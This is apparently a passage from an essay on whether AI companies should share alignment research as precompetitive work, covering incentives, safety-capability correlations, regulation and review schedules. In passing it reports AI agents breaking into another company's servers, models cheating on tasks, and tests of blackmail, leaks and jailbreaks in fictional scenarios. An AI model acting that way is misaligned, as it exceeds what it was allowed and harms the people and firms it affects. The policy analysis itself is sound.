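1. A serious failure at one company harms the others, because customers lose trust in AI or governments restrict everyone.
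2. This harm is greater than what the others gain from customers who leave the company that failed.
3. Competitors will use the safety methods they receive, and will have fewer failures as a result.
4. A company gains little from being the only one with a safety method, because customers can't easily tell which model is safer.

Some evidence supports the premise that failures harm everyone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Anthropic and Google also came under pressure to agree on standards.

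Whether a company's failure hurts its competitors more than it helps them depends on the failure. If a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the customer may switch to a competitor, which then profits. If an AI system helped someone cause a disaster, few people would care which company had made it. The argument for treating alignment work as precompetitive is therefore strongest for work on the rarest and worst failures.

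Customers also find these failures the hardest to compare. If one model can't solve a problem, the customer can try another in minutes. But suppose one model causes serious trouble once in 10,000 tasks and another once in 20,000. A customer who gives each of them 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no trouble with the first and a 95% chance with the second, and so will probably learn nothing about which is safer.

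An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose there are five companies, and one has a method that would reduce each competitor's chance of a serious accident from 5% to 3% a year. An accident at one company costs each of the others 1,000 in lost business but brings each of them 200 from customers who switch. Sharing the method with all four competitors is then worth 4 × 0.02 × 800 = 64 a year to the company. It should share the method if keeping it would earn 50 a year, but not if keeping it would earn 100. If only two of the four competitors used the method, sharing would be worth 32 a year, and the company would keep it in either case.

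The calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. If an accident would cost the public 10,000, a company looking only at its own profits ignores this when deciding whether to share safety research and how much of it to do. Companies might share all their safety research and still do far too little of it.

### When safety sells

*On closed-door AI safety research* gives several reasons why a company might benefit from keeping safety methods to itself. Business customers care about reliability, so a company might profit from a reputation as "the only safe lab". A method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks also makes the model more useful. If governments tighten their rules, a company that can already comply could win customers while its competitors catch up.

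In a 2025 study of self-driving cars by Sandhaus and colleagues, interviewees considered safety knowledge a competitive advantage. One called crash data "the new gold" because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to reach the market. A self-driving car company often can't operate until it has persuaded a regulator that its cars are safe, whereas AI companies have mostly been free to release a model and deal with its problems later. If AI companies also had to show that their models were safe before releasing them, alignment methods could quickly become more proprietary.

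A commenter replying to *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that customers will undervalue protection against catastrophes, because a company that chooses a slightly safer model reduces a risk that falls on everyone but receives only a tiny part of the benefit. The commenter compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, where few customers would pay much more for a product because its maker promised to emit less.

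Both points can be right, because they concern different harms. Customers will pay to avoid an agent that deletes their files or leaks their data, so a company gains by keeping the methods that prevent this to itself. Customers will probably pay much less to reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic. Companies should therefore find it easier to share work on catastrophic risks than on everyday reliability, at least until a regulator requires protection against catastrophes before release.

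### Adoption and faster progress

Competitors may also ignore what they receive. MCC's members left useful research unread even though they had paid for it. An AI company has even less reason to use a free safety method if it makes the model slower or more likely to refuse requests. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might hide such a method because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company wasn't using it.

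Preference training spread without encouragement because it was cheap and made models far more popular. Competitors often adopt safety methods most readily when those methods make their models more capable or easier to sell, which is a problem for anyone who wants to share safety methods without speeding up AI. For example, current work on helping people supervise models that know more than they do can also produce better training data.

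Methods with high capability spillover can still be worth sharing. If competitors would have found a method within a few months anyway, sharing it does little to speed up progress and may prevent some failures in the meantime. But the company has to estimate how long its competitors would take, and it has an incentive to overestimate because a longer estimate justifies keeping the method private.

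The shared-reputation argument is therefore strongest for inexpensive ways of preventing failures that the public would blame on the whole industry. Warnings about jailbreaks and reports of near misses usually qualify. A filter that wrongly refuses fewer requests usually doesn't, because it helps the company that has it win customers.

### Does safety track capability?

Safety work is harder to share without sharing capabilities if safety improves as models become more capable, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. According to *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), scores on many safety tests rise with general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore present an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety. But honesty, as measured by the MASK test, does not appear to improve with capability.

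Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They ranked models by their scores on two tests of knowledge and compared this with rankings on other tests:

| What the test measured | Correlation with knowledge in 20 or 21 models | Correlation in an expanded set of 40 or 41 |
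|---|---|---|
| Completing retail customer-service tasks | 0.60 | Not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting three published jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Models that knew more were clearly better at the customer-service tasks, but not consistently safer. The differences between the smaller and larger sets could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues compared only models from the same company, the average correlation between knowledge and safety was close to zero on both measures.

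Models with similar knowledge can behave very differently. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both answered about 33% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. On a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, where 1 is safest, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.81 and Mixtral 0.24. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable models, had the highest score in the comparison, 0.89. Its score may be high partly because the test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

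*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, similarly concludes that training aimed specifically at safety made agents less vulnerable than one would expect from greater capability alone.

These results suggest that companies have something worth sharing, because more capable models aren't automatically safer. They also weaken the case that safety has no exclusive value, since some companies' models are much safer than others of similar capability. A careful customer could notice the difference, at least for failures that a test can measure.

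None of these correlations measures capability spillover directly, because they compare finished models. Measuring how a method would affect a competitor's model requires training the same model with and without it. Canale's review of earlier work includes such a comparison for preference training. Preference training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) worse at some other tasks, but it made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better. A company that measured spillover only on small models would have expected the method to make competitors' models worse.

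### Where the drug and chip comparisons break down

Drug companies gained from testing the kidney markers together because the FDA could qualify the markers for all of them to use. No regulator qualifies alignment methods this way, so a company that adopts a competitor's monitor still has to convince its own customers and critics that the monitor works.

Regulation can move alignment work into or out of the precompetitive category, depending on how the rules are written. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risks to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report on them (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). If a law requires proof of safety without specifying which methods the regulator will accept, the first company with a convincing method may be able to sell its model while the others wait, which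 gives it more reason to keep the method secret. If the regulator instead approves a method for everyone to use, companies have a reason to pool their evidence for it.

Chipmakers could share the benefits of lithography research without telling each other much, because ASML sold them all the same machines. Alignment methods, however, usually spread only when someone describes them, which may reveal how a company trains its models. An independent firm might one day sell monitors or tests to every developer. Like ASML, it would learn from all its customers, and they might come to depend on it as heavily as chipmakers depend on ASML.

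SEMATECH's division between single steps and complete processes is a better guide. AI companies can similarly describe a safety technique without revealing the data, settings and order of training steps that produced their best model. This is harder when the technique works only as part of the full training process.

AI differs most from drug research in how quickly the boundary moves. Chas Bountra's milestones for drug research were four and six years apart. OpenAI took one year to go from publishing detailed instructions for preference training to withholding its method, and Google took five months to go from showing a model's full reasoning to showing only summaries. An AI consortium that took eighteen months to start, as some drug consortia did, might begin work on research that its members no longer wanted to share.

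### Who should decide

Today, each company mostly decides for itself which alignment work counts as precompetitive. It knows best what a result is worth to it, and it can decide quickly. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that, according to a lead researcher at Anthropic, teams weigh how useful a publication would be against the effort of writing it. Another Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished.

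Companies may have innocent reasons for leaving results unpublished, because writing a good paper takes time and some engineering work doesn't seem worth a paper. But outsiders can't distinguish a result that nobody had time to write up from one that a company suppressed because it looked bad. The company also has no reason to count the public benefits of publishing, and it can call almost anything dangerous or commercially sensitive.

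A joint body could compare several companies' work and notice when they are all keeping the same secret. The obvious candidate is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, although its reported tasks do not include classifying research as precompetitive. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

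李 reports that possible leaders include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. Respected outsiders would make the body more credible, but the companies would still decide how much to tell them. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that the new body would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations mainly to answer public concern.

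A joint body also has to be careful about competition law. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, argues that shared testing methods and common categories for reporting incidents are ordinarily good for competition, so long as safety isn't a pretext for a cartel or excluding rivals. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, suggests independent administrators and limits on who can see the information. A company could then submit a result for classification without first showing it to competitors.

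A government institute has no model to sell, so it can look at several companies' secrets and consider harm to the public. Gastfriend and Lee quote the bioethicist Kelly Edwards, who thought partnerships between government and the drug industry might need an "honest broker" to interpret and manage data. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test companies' models, so they have some of the necessary expertise.

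Government institutes may not have enough resources to classify research. According to 李, some of the people planning the new standards body think the American centre may lack the resources for the testing that advanced models need. Classifying research would add to its work. A government can also change its priorities abruptly, as when the Commerce Department withdrew Natcast's funding. And companies may tell an institute less if they suspect it will pass the information to a regulator.

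Probably none of these should make the whole decision alone. The company can best estimate the value of keeping work exclusive. Its estimates of danger and capability spillover deserve more suspicion, because either can be an excuse for secrecy. Government experts could check those estimates. Competition lawyers should review anything that involves a promise to hold back. A joint body could run the private exchanges for work that is safe to share among developers but not with the public.

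Each company could publish its safety research by default and record a reason whenever it doesn't. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes that outside auditors, bound to confidentiality, should have full access to a company's safety research and certify that the company meets a minimum standard of openness. These auditors could also check the recorded reasons. Companies could still keep valuable methods secret, but they would find it harder to hide embarrassing results by claiming commercial secrecy. The system would depend on companies keeping honest records, and if it were voluntary, it would mainly attract companies that were already fairly open.

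Some valuable results would still stay private. The prizes that Gastfriend and Lee recommended could help with these. If keeping a monitor secret is worth $20 million to a company, a $25 million prize for publishing a working monitor might persuade the company to release it. A donor or government would have to be sure that the public benefit was worth the money and that the company wouldn't have published the monitor anyway.

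### A review date for every decision

A decision about whether alignment work is precompetitive should expire, whoever makes it, because a method that gives a company an advantage this spring may be common knowledge by winter. Without a set date for reviewing the decision, the company has no particular reason to notice the change, and the people who understood the method may have moved on to other work.

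Suppose a secret stops being valuable at some unpredictable time. A company that reviews it every six months will discover this three months later on average, and one that reviews it every two years will discover it a year later on average. Six months seems about right for most alignment work, given how quickly the boundary of precompetitive research has moved. Google DeepMind already reportedly embargoes certain papers for six months, but an embargo is much more useful if publication follows automatically unless someone gives a new reason for delay.

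A review should also follow events such as the release of a new generation of models, the first use of a method in a product, or a law that requires a new kind of safety evidence. These events can suddenly change the value of a secret even if the research stays the same, as a contract competition did for the aerospace engineers who stopped sharing know-how beforehand.

The cost of alignment work also changes as models grow, and at different rates for different problems. Canale suggests measuring this with the formula

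B = aN^α

where B is the effort needed to reduce a problem to an acceptable level, N is the size of the model, and a and α are numbers that depend on the problem and the method. If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times the effort. In trials on open models with up to 72 billion parameters, α was about −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting a model's stated willingness to take risky actions. A tenfold increase in size would therefore make the first slightly cheaper to fix and the second about three times as expensive. The estimate for flattery was 0.89, which implies almost eight times the effort, but it was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

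Canale does not claim that these figures apply to the most advanced models. In the trials, costs also rose more steeply among the larger models, so results from small models may understate the cost for large ones. If a problem becomes much more expensive to fix as models grow, companies save more by working on it together, and research that was proprietary for small models may become precompetitive for large ones. Better methods can reduce the cost again. Estimates of the savings from sharing can therefore go out of date with each new generation of models.

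A company that withholds a method can release it after a later review, but it can't take back a method that competitors have already read. This is a good reason for caution with dangerous details but a weak one for keeping everything else private, because a company that has published one version of a monitor can still decide at the next review whether to publish its successor.
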